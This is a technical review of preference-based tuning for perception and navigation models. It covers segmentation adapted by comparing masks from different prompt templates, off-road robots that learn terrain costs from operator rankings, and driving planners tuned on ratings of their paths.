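Here p is the model's probability that the pixel belongs to the object, and y is 1 if the mask includes the pixel and 0 if it doesn't. If three pixels have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, a mask with only the first two gets a score of −0.28, and one with only the first gets −0.41. *SARFA* instead converts the quality scores that SAM gives its own masks into probabilities. *SARFA*'s DPO term therefore mainly trains SAM to choose among its masks, while ordinary training on true masks improves the outlines.

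Boxes are harder to handle because most detectors give each class a probability but output a box's position as plain numbers. A frame also contains many boxes, so one candidate may place the cyclist better while the other places the lorry better. Two other methods train perception models on rewards and don't need a person to compare two outputs. In *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, Pinto (2023) used reinforcement learning to tune models for object detection and other tasks on a computed score. In *Semantic segmentation with reward*, Ting, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained segmentation models on feedback about the quality of single pixels or whole images.

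### Region-localized preference optimization

*Preference-Guided Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Prompt Disagreement* (Jang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports the most thorough test of preferences as a replacement for masks. They adapted open-vocabulary models, which label every pixel using class names that the user supplies as text. The software puts each name into a template such as "a photo of a small cyclist". Different templates give different masks for the same image, especially when the image is unlike the training data, and these masks are the candidates to compare.

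For each image, the method runs the model with 14 templates and averages the 14 sets of class probabilities. It then calculates the entropy at each pixel, keeps the 5% of pixels with the highest values, and draws a rectangle around the largest connected patch of them. Of the 91 possible pairs of templates, it selects the one whose labels differ at the most pixels inside the rectangle. The annotator sees these two candidates and decides which is better within the rectangle. The comparison covers only a small region because each candidate may be better in a different part of the image.

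The loss has the same form as before, with an average log probability S in place of ln π:

L = −ln σ(β[(S_w − S_w,ref) − (S_l − S_l,ref)])

S_w is the average log probability that the model gives to its own labels inside the rectangle when it uses the winning template. S_l is the same quantity for the losing template, and the other two terms come from the frozen reference model.

The average gives each class equal weight, so that large objects don't dominate small ones. Suppose the winning candidate labels 90 pixels as road and 10 as cyclist, and training raises the cyclist probability on those 10 pixels from 0.5 to 0.6 while the road probabilities stay the same. A plain average of log-probability over pixels would rise by 0.018, but the class-balanced average would rise by 0.091.

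A second loss covers the rest of the image. It treats the winning template's predictions there as correct labels wherever their confidence is above 0.8, and trains the losing template to match them. This keeps the update from disrupting predictions in areas that nobody judged.

Training changes only small adapters with 71,681 parameters, or 0.017% of the model's 434 million. The method uses each image once, for one comparison and one training step. A step takes 1.6 seconds on a data-centre GPU, compared with 0.07 seconds for an ordinary prediction.

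Jang and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets, from satellite images to X-rays. They used 64 training images from each dataset, apart from two that had only 8 and 32. The table gives results averaged over all the datasets for CAT-Seg-L, the model that gained most.

| Adaptation | Human input | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 35.26 |
| Averaging the 14 predictions | None | 34.74 |
| Choosing the best template for each dataset | A full mask per image | 38.20 |
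| Training on clicks | One click per object | 42.41 |
| Training on preferences | One choice per image | 45.88 |
| Training on masks, one step per image | A full mask per image | 46.67 |
| Training on masks, 200 passes | A full mask per image | 53.17 |

Preferences gave 93% of the improvement from full masks when the model used each mask once. But they gave only 59% of the improvement from training on the masks many times, as someone who has paid for masks would normally do. The other three models gained 6.6 to 7.1 points from preferences.

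Four images per dataset raised the average to 38.26, and 16 raised it to 42.31. Going from 64 to 128 images did not raise it further. After four comparisons, scores had risen 11.5 points on medical images but only 0.2 points on general scenes.

Even with 64 images, six of the 18 datasets account for about three-quarters of the total gain. A quarter comes from one dataset of photographs of cracks in concrete and asphalt, where the score rose from 25.3 to 74.4. On the four datasets of general scenes, the average gain was 3.1 points. Preferences seem to help most where the model matches a class name to the wrong objects. Fog is a different problem because it obscures objects, such as cyclists, that the model can otherwise recognize.

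### How much the answers themselves contributed

A simulated annotator, rather than a person, provided the preferences in these runs. It compared both candidates with the true mask and chose the one with the greater overlap inside the rectangle. To imitate human error, Jang and colleagues reversed 20% of the answers at random, which reduced the model's gain from 10.6 points to about 8.

A harsher test reversed every answer where the candidates' overlap scores differed by less than 0.15. Judging by the distribution of the differences, this affected between a third and two-thirds of the comparisons. The average still reached 42.43, 7 points above the unadapted model. Reviewers' mistakes on close comparisons evidently matter little. The result also leaves unclear how much of the gain depends on the answers at all.

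The ablations don't show how much of the gain came from the annotator's choices and how much from self-training. Removing the preference loss lowered the score from 45.88 to 40.51, and removing only the loss for the rest of the image lowered it to 43.45. But the loss for the rest of the image also depends on which candidate won, so both versions still used the annotator's choices. A run with random choices would separate the two effects, but Jang and colleagues don't report one. If random errors kept lowering the score at the same rate, entirely random choices would still give a gain of about 4 points.

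The source of the candidates mattered more than the errors did. Generating them by switching off random parts of the network, as in Nam and colleagues' method, gave an average of only 39.09 and left the model worse on general scenes than before adaptation. Flipping and rescaling the image gave 44.66, close to the 45.88 from templates. Using only the five templates without size words gave 43.79.

Twenty people also judged 30 pairs each, to check whether the simulated annotator resembles a person. They agreed with it in 92% of cases, and in 84% of cases where the overlap scores differed by less than 0.04. Their answers were used only to measure agreement, not to train a model. A judgement took 9.4 seconds on average, much longer than the same-or-different answers in the 2010 experiment. At that rate, 64 comparisons would take about ten minutes. That is very little time for a review after the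 drive, but even a single answer could come too late for a car on the road.

### Driving images

One of the 18 datasets, BDD100K, contains driving scenes. Preferences on four images raised CAT-Seg-L's score on it from 48.23 to 49.59, and preferences on 64 images raised it to 50.58. Full masks, used once each, raised it to 51.59. Preferences therefore captured most of the gain from one pass over the masks, though that gain was small. SAN-B, a smaller model of another design, gained 2.4 points from preferences.

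BDD100K includes night and rain, but Jang and colleagues give no separate scores for them. They left out four datasets from the same benchmark that had no training images or were no longer available, including Dark Zurich, a set of night-time driving images. They also tested each adapted model only on the dataset it had adapted to, so they did not measure whether it had become less accurate on other data.

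The method's question selection may be poorly suited to driving. Its questions cover only the largest connected patch among the most uncertain 5% of pixels, which will more often be a strip of pavement or a dark hedge than a distant person. In a frame of 1280 by 720 pixels, that 5% is 46,080 pixels, while a pedestrian 50 m away covers about 340 (10 by 34) in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. An obvious change would be to ask about the patch that matters most to the planner, but this would need testing.

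No published study appears to have tuned a detector or segmentation model on preferences and then tested it separately in fog, rain, snow or darkness. Mahin and colleagues list domain adaptation, synthetic weather and specialized network designs as the main approaches to bad weather. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026), which is typical of recent work, fine-tunes a YOLOv8 detector on labels from SAM3, a much larger segmentation model. The largest gain came on a residential street in direct sunlight, and every model scored lowest on an unlit highway.

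Researchers have used preferences to train models for related problems. *Diffusion Distillation With Direct Preference Optimization For Efficient 3D LiDAR Scene Completion* (2025) trains a model to fill in sparse lidar scans, and *VL-DPO* (2026) tunes a model that plans the car's path. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Fine-Tune Vision Models* (Sompura, 2025), which is aimed at industrial uses, reports that human feedback helps vision models adapt to new scenes with fewer labels. None of these papers shows whether having people compare masks would help a car detect a cyclist in fog.

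### Medical images and infrared fusion

Most other preference-tuned segmentation models are for medicine, and they use preferences alongside true masks. The table compares them with Jang and colleagues' method and with a method for combining infrared and visible images (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Fusion in Your Way*).

| Source | Images | Where the candidates come from | What decides the winner | Other use of true masks |
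|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | 18 varied datasets | Text templates | Overlap with the true mask | None |
| *Enhancing SAM with Efficient Prompting and Preference Optimization* | Medical | Probability thresholds | A virtual annotator's ratings or rankings | Earlier training on part of the data |
| *SARFA* | Medical | SAM's alternative masks | Similarity to the true mask in measured image features | In the same loss |
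| Nam and colleagues | Medical | Random parts of the network switched off | Overlap with the true mask | Earlier training, and in the same loss |
| Su and colleagues | Road scenes | Different mixes of infrared and visible light | People, a vision-language model, or computed task scores | None in the fusion loss |

Nam and colleagues first train a model on true masks for 100 passes. For the next 200 passes, they add the DPO loss and generate new candidates every 50 passes. They report sharper boundaries and less overfitting than with ordinary training. Because they use the true mask both to choose the preferred candidate and directly in the loss, their results show that preferences can help a model learn more from existing masks, but not that preferences can replace those masks.

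The comparisons are also easier than those a human reviewer would face. Nam and colleagues accept a pair only if the candidates' Dice scores, which measure overlap with the true mask, differ by at least 0.3. In Jang and colleagues' runs, a third of the pairs differed by less than 0.04 on their own overlap measure.

*SAMPO-Path* (2025) comes closer to testing new conditions. Its model was trained on 10% of one collection of tissue images and then tested on others without further tuning. On the same measure, it scored 87.0 on one collection of cell images and 62.7 on another. The collections differ in difficulty as well as appearance, so the gap doesn't measure how much the shift reduced accuracy.

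Su and colleagues' work is the closest to night driving. An infrared camera shows a warm pedestrian on a dark street, while an ordinary camera shows road markings and signs. Their diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise step by step, merges the two images into one, producing candidates at five settings from mostly infrared to mostly visible light. The probability of a finished image is hard to calculate, so the method measures how much better the tuned model removes noise from the preferred image than the reference model does, and compares this with the same measurement for the rejected image.

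Three people supplied preferences, each for 100 images from a different dataset. They clicked on a region and chose its best and worst versions. Training on their choices changed the regions they cared about and kept the rest of the image close to the original. Su and colleagues judged these results on image quality. To improve segmentation and detection, they instead computed preferences by running a segmentation model or a detector on each candidate image and comparing its output with the true labels.

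Those computed preferences helped only slightly. The segmentation score on MSRS, a dataset of road scenes, rose from 55.21 to 55.96, while ordinary DPO without the region restriction gave 55.20. Detection on M3FD, another infrared and visible dataset, rose from 43.19 to 43.40 mAP at the best setting of β and fell to 42.77 at the worst. The gain was larger, from 49.9 to 51.6, in a second comparison with a differently trained detector. In the first detection comparison, the average rose but the score for people fell from 39.7 to 39.5. Two older fusion methods without preference tuning scored about 43 for people.

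Human preferences might have helped the detector even less. Su and colleagues suggest that in complicated scenes their annotators cared more about a coherent picture than about local detail. In Mohamed and Huang's fog study, the images that people found more realistic were no better for training a detector. To improve a perception model, people should probably compare its boxes or masks, where a missing pedestrian counts as an error, rather than its input images.

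The fusion model takes 1.7 seconds for an image of only 256 by 256 pixels, which is too slow for use while driving. Su and colleagues propose using it offline to produce examples for training a faster model.

### Objects missing from both candidates

Preferences can only rank the outputs a model proposes. If both candidates miss a cyclist, choosing between them provides no information that the cyclist is there. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that when all templates give similarly wrong masks, picking the less wrong one offers little guidance.

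The method can miss such a cyclist at several points. If all 14 templates confidently label the cyclist as road, the entropy is low, so the method won't place its rectangle there. If the rectangle covers the cyclist anyway, the loss raises the winning template's confidence in "road" and lowers the losing template's, but the two templates share adapters, so these changes largely cancel. Outside the rectangle, the method can make the error worse. If the winning template gives "road" a probability of 0.85 at the cyclist's pixels, which exceeds the 0.8 limit, the method trains the losing template to label the cyclist as road too.

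However, the argument applies only to what one comparison can teach about one image, and a model can still apply what it learned from other images. If reviewers repeatedly prefer masks that include faint cyclists at 30 m, the tuned model may start to find cyclists at 50 m that it would have missed before. Jang and colleagues' results support this. Choosing the best existing template for each dataset gave 38.20, but training on preferences gave 45.88, so the tuned model did more than select among its original outputs. The difficulty is greatest when the model almost never detects a kind of object in the new conditions, because it then has few examples to learn from.

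More varied candidates are one possible remedy. Mahin and colleagues' YOLO11m detector found 36% of pedestrians at night. If each candidate had a 36% chance of including a given pedestrian and candidates made their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one included the pedestrian would be 59% with two candidates and 99.8% with 14. But candidates from one network make many of the same mistakes, and if they all made the same ones, adding candidates would leave the chance at 36%. Lowering the threshold can reveal a cyclist to whom the model gives a probability of 0.3, but if the model's estimate is 0.01, a threshold low enough to include the cyclist would also add many false objects.

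Candidates can also come from a clearer version of the image. *RemoteShield* (2026) does this for a model that answers questions about satellite images. It collects answers to equivalent clean and degraded versions of the same question, picks the best and worst, and trains the model to prefer the best one in both conditions. For driving, engineers could add artificial fog to a clear recording and offer the clear frame's mask as a candidate for the foggy frame, which would restore the missing cyclist. But if the clear frame's mask is reliable, they could train on it directly as a pseudo-label, without having anyone compare it with a worse one.

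Corrections deal with the problem directly, since a person can click on a cyclist that no candidate contains. *Few Clicks Suffice* (2023) tests click-based adaptation of segmentation models on ACDC's images of fog, night, rain and snow, the conditions missing from the preference studies. But clicks can be worse training data than preferences. In Jang and colleagues' comparison, one click on every object gave a score of 42.41, lower than the score from one preference per image, and on satellite and aerial images it made the model slightly worse. A preference covers every pixel in a region, but with a click the model has to infer the outline from a single labelled point.

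The two kinds of feedback can be combined, because a corrected mask and the original also form a preference pair. DPO can train the model on this pair even though the model would never have proposed the corrected mask itself. The limitation comes from letting the model supply both candidates, not from the loss. But once the reviewer has outlined the cyclist, ordinary training on that outline is simpler and probably at least as effective.

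A second sensor can add candidates that the camera could not produce. In the infrared method, a version made mostly from infrared light may show a pedestrian who is invisible in the ordinary image, and a reviewer can then choose it. But most of the benefit probably comes from the sensor itself. The fused images gave a segmentation score of 55.21 before preference tuning, and tuning raised it by only 0.75. The reviewer also needs to see the second sensor's data, because someone looking only at a dark camera image can't know which candidate is right.

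### Preferences from one domain used in another

No perception study has tested whether a model tuned on preferences collected mainly in clear weather also improves in fog. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) examined a similar question for language models in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They used human preferences between summaries to train models to summarize informal Reddit posts, then tested the models on news articles. Another language model judged whether each summary was better than a reference summary. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's win rate in percent.

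| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Example summaries of Reddit posts | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| The same, then DPO on human preferences about Reddit summaries | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| A larger model's summaries of Reddit posts, with DPO | 90.5 | 62.9 |
| A larger model's summaries of news articles, without DPO | 95.7 | 83.4 |
| A larger model's summaries of news articles, with DPO | 95.8 | 78.5 |

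Preferences about Reddit summaries carried over to news, adding 22 points there and 30 on Reddit. But examples from news helped far more. When the same larger model supplied the examples, switching them from Reddit to news raised the DPO result on news from 62.9 to 78.5. Once the model had learned from news examples, the preference step lowered its score. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that how a model adapts to the new domain matters more than which preference method it uses.

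A small gap between domains can be misleading. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that generates new outputs throughout training, scored only 3.8 points lower on news than on Reddit, while DPO scored 31.8 points lower. But the two methods scored almost the same on news, at 58.8 and 58.1. GRPO had the smaller gap mainly because it did worse on Reddit.

The size of the effect also varied with the task and the model. Models tuned on answers to engineering questions did about as well on cooking questions, although a stricter judge penalized some of them for answering like engineers. In a safety test with another model, OLMo-3-7B, DPO undid earlier training, and the share of safe answers in the new domain fell from 95.6% to 63.1%.

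The outputs also became more alike. On a scale where higher values mean more varied meanings, summaries scored 0.46 after ordinary training on Reddit examples, 0.24 after DPO on Reddit preferences, and about 0.08 after DPO on the larger model's news summaries. About a tenth of the summaries in that last group followed a stock pattern beginning "The article discusses", and the judge's scores didn't reflect the problem.

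This is only indirect evidence for perception. A news article is as legible as a Reddit post, but fog removes part of the signal, so the transfer from clear weather to fog could well be worse. The loss of variety may matter even more for a perception model than for a language model. If tuning makes a model's candidate masks more alike, the reviewer has less to choose between in each comparison, and a cyclist missing from one candidate is more likely to be missing from the other.

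## New terrain and operators' preferences in off-road robots

Off-road robotics researchers have run the kind of field test that is missing for preference-tuned segmentation models. A robot crossing a park could drive over a lawn or a flower bed, but its operator may want it to stay on the gravel path. Several groups have collected these preferences as rankings of terrain, used them to change how a robot judges the ground, and then let the robot drive.

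### From an image to a map of costs

Traversability estimation gives each patch of ground a score for how well the robot can cross it. A network condenses each part of the camera image into a list of features, and a few further layers turn the features into a score. The software then uses the camera's calibration to place the scores on an overhead grid called a costmap. The planner adds up the costs along possible routes and picks the one with the lowest total.

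Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a 30 m gravel path or a 20 m shortcut over grass. If its planner assigns a cost of 1 per metre to gravel and 1.2 to grass, the path totals 30 and the shortcut 24, so the robot crosses the grass. If the planner assigns grass a cost of 2 per metre, the shortcut totals 40 and the robot stays on the path. The route therefore depends on how far apart the two costs are as well as on which is higher.

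A robot can assign the wrong traversal cost to terrain for two reasons. It may misidentify the ground, for example by mistaking wet gravel for mud, or it may identify grass correctly but assign it a cost that doesn't match the operator's preferences. A change in the ground's appearance is a covariate shift, while a new operator with different preferences causes a concept shift.

### Why new ground misleads a model

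Rain darkens soil, shadows break a path into light and dark patches, and snow hides the surface, so familiar ground can look unlike anything in the training data. Mistaking a hazard for familiar ground is more dangerous. *PIVOT* (2026) points out that two objects of similar shape can respond very differently when a robot touches them. For example, a tuft of grass bends, but a rock of the same height doesn't. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) reports that WayFASTER, a learned traversability model, treated a log as passable in one field test and failed to detect leaf-covered rocks in another, where the robot got stuck.

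*Towards Capability-Aware Traversability Navigation for Unstructured Environments* (2026) notes that terrain correctly labeled "grass" or "dirt" isn't always safe to cross, because safety also depends on the robot and the local shape of the ground. Snow can change a route's appearance and the robot's ability to drive it at the same time. *Toward Teach and Repeat Across Seasonal Deep Snow Accumulation* (2025) describes a robot repeating a route in winter that it had learned in November, before any snow. Snowbanks had changed its lidar and radar scans, and the researchers had to flatten the trail with a snowmobile, which also helped the robot move.

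### How much accuracy the models lose

The clearest figures come from *Excavating in the Wild* (Hagmanns, Mortimer and colleagues, 2024), which tested segmentation models on recordings from an excavator and a four-legged robot at new sites, including a quarry and a landfill. The models had been trained on GOOSE, a set of off-road recordings from one vehicle in a fairly small region. With broad categories such as vegetation and terrain, one camera model scored 38.7 mIoU. Fine-tuning on about 4,000 labelled frames from the new machines and sites raised its score to 63.6. A lidar model improved from 30.9 to 63.8. With detailed classes, the camera model scored 15.1 before fine-tuning and 43.8 after. The sites, machines and camera positions all changed together, so the figures don't show how much of the loss came from the terrain.

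A newer network trained on both sets of recordings scored 84.5 in a contest, according to the *Technical Report for ICRA 2025 GOOSE 2D Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2025). Models with only a few broad classes may also transfer better. *OFFSEG* (2021) reports 74.4 mIoU on an Indian campus for a model trained on RUGD, an outdoor dataset recorded elsewhere.

RELLIS-3D, another common off-road dataset, is poorly suited to measuring the effect of a change of site. The *RELLIS-3D Dataset* (2020) paper acknowledges that all the data came from a single facility, and *Knowledge Distillation for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) counts only five scenes. Researchers can still use it to study the effect of a new sensor. *Analysis of LiDAR Configurations on Off-road Semantic Segmentation Performance* (2023) found that segmentation performance dropped significantly when a model trained on one lidar received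 data from another.

Losses between seasons are harder to measure, because few off-road datasets repeat a route across seasons, and those few show little change between seasons. *FoMo* (2026), recorded in a Canadian forest, is meant to fill this gap. Its robot ran on tracks in snow and on wheels in other seasons, so the penalty a planner should assign to a surface changed along with the surface's appearance.

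In *Wait, That Feels Familiar*, Karnan, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of darkness in actual driving. They trained a cost function on daytime data, using the operator's preferences for every terrain in the test. In one place, the robot stayed on preferred ground for the whole route by day but only 72% of it at night. In another, the share fell only to 94% at night, but the robot's path was almost nine times as far from a human driver's as by day.

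### Comparisons that retrain a small part of the model

In the most recent of these systems, Schwaiger, Seyser and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Priors to Field Adaptation*, keep a vision-language model frozen and train only about 8,200 numbers on top of it. These numbers describe 16 prototypes, which are typical directions in the model's feature space, each with a value t_k between 0 and 1. The score of a patch of ground is

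s = Σ π_k t_k

where π_k measures how similar the patch is to prototype k, scaled so that the 16 similarities add up to 1. A patch that is 70% soil (value 0.9), 20% bush (0.3) and 10% wall (0) scores 0.69.

To give feedback, a person compares two marked points and decides which is easier to drive on, or that they are equal. Before any comparisons, the researchers trained the values on 307 general rules written by a language model. With these rules alone, the system's answers differed from people's on 26.3% of comparisons from WayFAST, a mostly off-road dataset, when scores within 0.25 of each other counted as equal.

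Without the rules, training on comparisons assembled from RUGD gave 19.0% disagreement on WayFAST, while training on about 19,900 comparisons from WayFAST gave 12.8%. The difference is another measure of how much a change of site increases disagreement, although the two sets of comparisons also came from different labelling processes. Starting from the rules and then training on WayFAST gave 12.3%, about the same as the 12.5% from a network trained end to end on those comparisons.

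Schwaiger and colleagues tested the system only on recordings. They also found that the prototype whose closest description was "ditch" had a high value. Either the description is wrong or the system has learned to prefer ditches, and the value alone can't show which is true.

Schreiber and Driggs-Campbell (2025), in *Do You Know the Way?*, built a robot that stops for human feedback when its camera image differs enough from those already labelled. A person compares two pixels in the new image, then one of its pixels with a pixel from an earlier image. Each answer takes about 1.5 seconds. The software retrains a small network from scratch on all the answers so far, which takes a tenth of a second and avoids forgetting. DINOv2, the large image model that supplies the features, stays frozen.

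In a realistic simulator, this robot completed 47 of 50 runs of about 50 m and typically waited about a minute per run for answers. With a higher threshold for asking, the wait fell to between 18 and 31 seconds, but the robot completed only 40 runs. A version trained beforehand on 4,858 labelled images from the same environments completed all 50 without asking anything. Schreiber and Driggs-Campbell checked their models on real photographs but didn't drive a real robot.

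### Preferences as an input

*Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning* (Mao, Warnell and colleagues, 2025) describes SPACER, a system that needs no training after it is deployed. The operator clicks on pairs of ground patches and indicates which patch is better and how strongly they prefer it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network takes these preferences and an overhead image as input and produces a costmap. Given new pairs, it produces a new map in a single pass without changing its weights.

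The strength α sets the difference between the two costs through the Bradley–Terry formula:

H₂ − H₁ = ln[(1 + α)/(1 − α)]

Here H₁ is the cost of the better terrain and H₂ is the cost of the worse one. A strength of 0.5 gives a difference of 1.1, and 0.9 gives 2.9. The operator can therefore express whether grass is slightly or much worse than gravel, which determines whether the robot takes the shortcut or the path in the earlier example.

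Mao and colleagues planned routes on seven aerial maps and measured how far each route's cost exceeded the lowest possible. SPACER had the smallest excess on five maps, and its predecessor PACER on the other two. The researchers also compared predicted with correct costs on 860 images from RELLIS-3D. For one set of preferences, the average error was 0.106 for SPACER and 0.137 for PACER. It was 0.037 for a segmentation model that was trained on RELLIS-3D's own labels and given the correct cost of every class. SPACER was also given the operator's preferences, so much of its remaining error probably came from misidentifying the terrain. But many of the dataset's labels are wrong or coarse, and the segmentation model had learned to reproduce them.

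Unlike SPACER, PACER was tested in the field. Mao, Warnell and colleagues (2024) gave PACER three ranked pairs of terrain patches, without saying how strong each preference was, and changed no weights during the tests. They drove a wheeled robot at four places on a university campus, although the training images came from a four-legged robot. A trial succeeded if the robot reached its goal without help and without crossing unwanted terrain.

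PACER succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. A terrain classifier with a fixed penalty for each class succeeded in 12, and STERLING, which judges small patches one at a time, succeeded in six. But all the training images had come from the same campus, so the test is better evidence of how PACER handles a new robot than of how it handles new terrain. PACER also assumes flat ground, so it can't avoid a concrete kerb if the operator prefers concrete.

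### Matching new ground by feel

Karnan and colleagues' system, PATERN, uses a ranking of terrains that the operator gives before the drive. In their main tests, the ranking was concrete, then grass, then marble rocks. A four-legged robot records images of the ground and two seconds of data on its body's rotation and vertical acceleration, its joint movements and how far its feet sink in. One network condenses the images and another condenses the body data, so that samples of the same terrain get similar representations.

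Pebble paving looks new to the robot, but walking on it produces body data much like concrete's. After the robot has walked over the paving, the software finds the known terrain with the most similar body data and gives the paving that terrain's rank. It then retrains the image network, which has about 250,000 parameters, and the function that turns the network's output into a preference. The body-data network doesn't change, and nobody has to answer a new question.

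The researchers tested the system at two places by day and by night, with five trials each.

| Test | Route on preferred ground, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pebble paving, day | 94% | 100% |
| Same place, night | 72% | 98% |
| Bushes and tree shadows, day | 81% | 100% |
| Same place, night | 100% | 100% |

In the last row's test, the robot stayed on preferred ground even before adapting, but it strayed far from the human driver's path. Adaptation cut that distance by 87%, an improvement the row doesn't show. The researchers tested each adapted model in the place it had learned from, so the table doesn't show how it would do somewhere new. In a longer test, after five minutes of extra data on dirt, bushes and mulch, the robot walked three miles of a riverside trail in about an hour, and the operator had to correct it once because of the terrain.

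The robot has to step on new ground before it can judge it, which is risky if the ground is deep mud. It also needs earlier experience of ground that feels similar. Feel is also only a proxy for what the operator wants. Karnan and colleagues give flower beds as an example of ground that operators want to protect, but if a flower bed feels like a soft lawn, PATERN would rank it the same as the lawn.

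### Learning from a short drive

Wild Visual Navigation needs no ranking. Mattamala, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Wild Visual Navigation*, had an operator steer a four-legged robot for a few minutes while the software compared the commanded velocity with the velocity the robot achieved:

e = ½[(v̄_x − v_x)² + (v̄_y − v_y)²]

Here v̄ is the commanded velocity and v is the actual velocity. If the operator commands 1 m/s straight ahead and the robot moves at 0.9 m/s, the error is 0.005. If thick vegetation slows it to 0.4 m/s, the error is 0.18 and the ground gets a lower score. A small network learns on board to predict the score from the features of a frozen image model.

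This signal measures what the robot can do, so it doesn't distinguish a footpath from a lawn if the robot walks equally well on both. But the operator's choice of route adds a preference indirectly, because the software treats ground as impassable unless it resembles ground the robot has crossed. After less than two minutes of training on a park footpath, the robot followed the path for hundreds of metres at a time and avoided the grass. It completed runs of 0.5, 0.55 and 1.4 km, with an operator steering at junctions and stepping in when it mistook muddy patches for the path. In woodland, after two minutes of guided driving, it reached all eight goals.

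A ranking can show that grass is acceptable but second best, which a route can't. Training mainly on ground that a robot has crossed can also make it too cautious. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) reports excessive traversal costs where grass turns to brush, because the training data contained no explicit examples of unusual but passable ground. *CREStE* (2025) describes a system for urban robots in which people provide alternative routes to contrast with a good one.

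Schreiber and Driggs-Campbell compared Wild Visual Navigation in the simulator with their own robot, which stopped to ask for human input and completed 47 of 50 runs. Wild Visual Navigation completed 11 when it learned only during the run, and 45 after five minutes of guided driving in the same environment. If someone can drive the robot around first, the choice between the two methods therefore depends mostly on whether the operator has preferences that a short drive can't show.

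### Which of the two problems the preferences solved

PACER's training had three stages, and testing after each one nearly separates recognizing terrain from valuing it. The table gives the percentage of the planned route on the operator's preferred ground, for aerial maps of familiar and new places. The usual ranking puts concrete above grass, for example, and the reversed ranking flips every such pair.

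| Training so far | Familiar, usual ranking | Familiar, reversed | New, usual ranking | New, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images with the usual ranking | 96 | 19 | 61 | 23 |
| Shuffled rankings added | 71 | 69 | 65 | 40 |
| Artificial ground textures added | 77 | 70 | 88 | 66 |

After the first stage, the network recognized familiar ground but did not adapt to an operator's unusual preferences. Shuffled rankings largely fixed this, but made results somewhat worse for operators with ordinary preferences. They hardly helped with the usual ranking in new places, where the large gain came only with the artificial textures. The network therefore learned from the preference data how to rate ground it could already recognize, but needed more varied images to recognize the rest. The last stage also ran for 100 passes through the data, compared with five for the second, which may account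 for some of its gain.

The pairs an operator supplies also help the robot recognize terrain, because they contain pictures of the ground. When the three pairs showed only terrains that were absent from a new place, the share of the route on preferred ground fell from 82% to 54%, and 44% of the route crossed the least preferred ground. In PATERN, recognizing terrain and valuing it are easier to tell apart, because the body sensors identify the new ground and the operator's ranking only determines how desirable it is.

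Deciding how to value terrain remains a problem even when the terrain is familiar. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PATH*, had 15 people steer a robot by remote control over the same hillside, for a total of 225 runs, and used a questionnaire to classify them as aggressive, neutral or conservative drivers. The network produces five cost estimates for each patch of ground, and the software combines them according to the driver's type. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the aggressive setting uses their mean, 0.30, and the conservative setting uses the highest, 0.70.

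The conservative setting produced routes that lay on average 0.15 m from those of a conservative driver whom the network hadn't trained on, and 0.61 m from those of an aggressive one. With the aggressive setting, the distances were 0.58 and 0.17 m. The smallest gap between a recommended route and an obstacle was 0.62 m with the conservative setting and 0.18 m with the aggressive one. The experiment had only one test driver of each type and used the same hillside as in training, so it shows that one network can serve different preferences, but not that it can do so on new terrain.

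### Why slow robots can afford more errors

The robot in the PATH study never exceeded 1.2 m/s. At that speed, a robot that reacts in half a second and brakes at 1 m/s² stops in about 1.3 m. A car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) that reacts as fast and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 26 m. A 50 kg robot at 1.2 m/s has 36 joules of kinetic energy, while a 1,500 kg car at 15 m/s has almost 170,000. A slow robot, unlike a car in traffic, can also stop for a minute to ask questions.

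Most errors in these studies also had mild consequences. A trial counted as a failure if the robot cut across a lawn, and an operator was usually ready to take over. PATERN's robot had a separate lidar system for avoiding obstacles, so a wrong preference could send it onto the wrong surface but was less likely to make it hit a tree. On a road, the worst perception error is failing to detect a person, which ranking surfaces can't correct.

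A slow robot can still make harmful mistakes. On the riverside trail, the operator was there partly to keep the robot out of the water. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* describes tests in which a robot using only its local sensors climbed an embankment and came dangerously close to the water, because it couldn't see the flat ground beyond. A robot that learns by trying out terrain can't learn from a fall that destroys it, so someone needs to mark such places in advance.

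## Driving and navigation policies tuned on human judgements

In driving, too, most tuning on human judgements changes the vehicle's path but not what it detects. This is convenient for developers because a planner usually proposes several paths for people to compare, and people can judge a path without checking bounding boxes in six camera images. But if fog or a new camera has made the detections worse, choosing a better path helps only as far as the planner can compensate for the perception model's errors.

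### Ratings and preferences between paths

Waymo's dataset paper *WOD-E2E* (2025) introduced the rater feedback score, which is based on human ratings of paths. The dataset holds 4,021 stretches of driving, totaling about 12 hours, chosen for situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. For each rated scene, people score three possible paths from 0 to 10. A planner whose path comes close enough to one of the three receives that path's score, and the rater feedback score is the average over scenes.

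*VL-DPO* uses these ratings to test a planner that builds a path from small movements, much as a language model builds a sentence from words. The planner gives every path a probability, so the DPO loss applies without the workarounds that masks need. For each scene, the planner proposes 12 paths. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives recent camera images and overhead drawings of the paths, assesses possible hazards and picks one path. This path is then paired with each of the other 11 to form the preference pairs.

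The preferences thus come from a model, while people supply the test scores and the top-rated paths that the planner imitates.

| Training after pretraining | Rater feedback score | Average distance from the top-rated path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| The model's preferences | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of people's top-rated paths | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation and people's preferences | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
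| Imitation and the model's preferences | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

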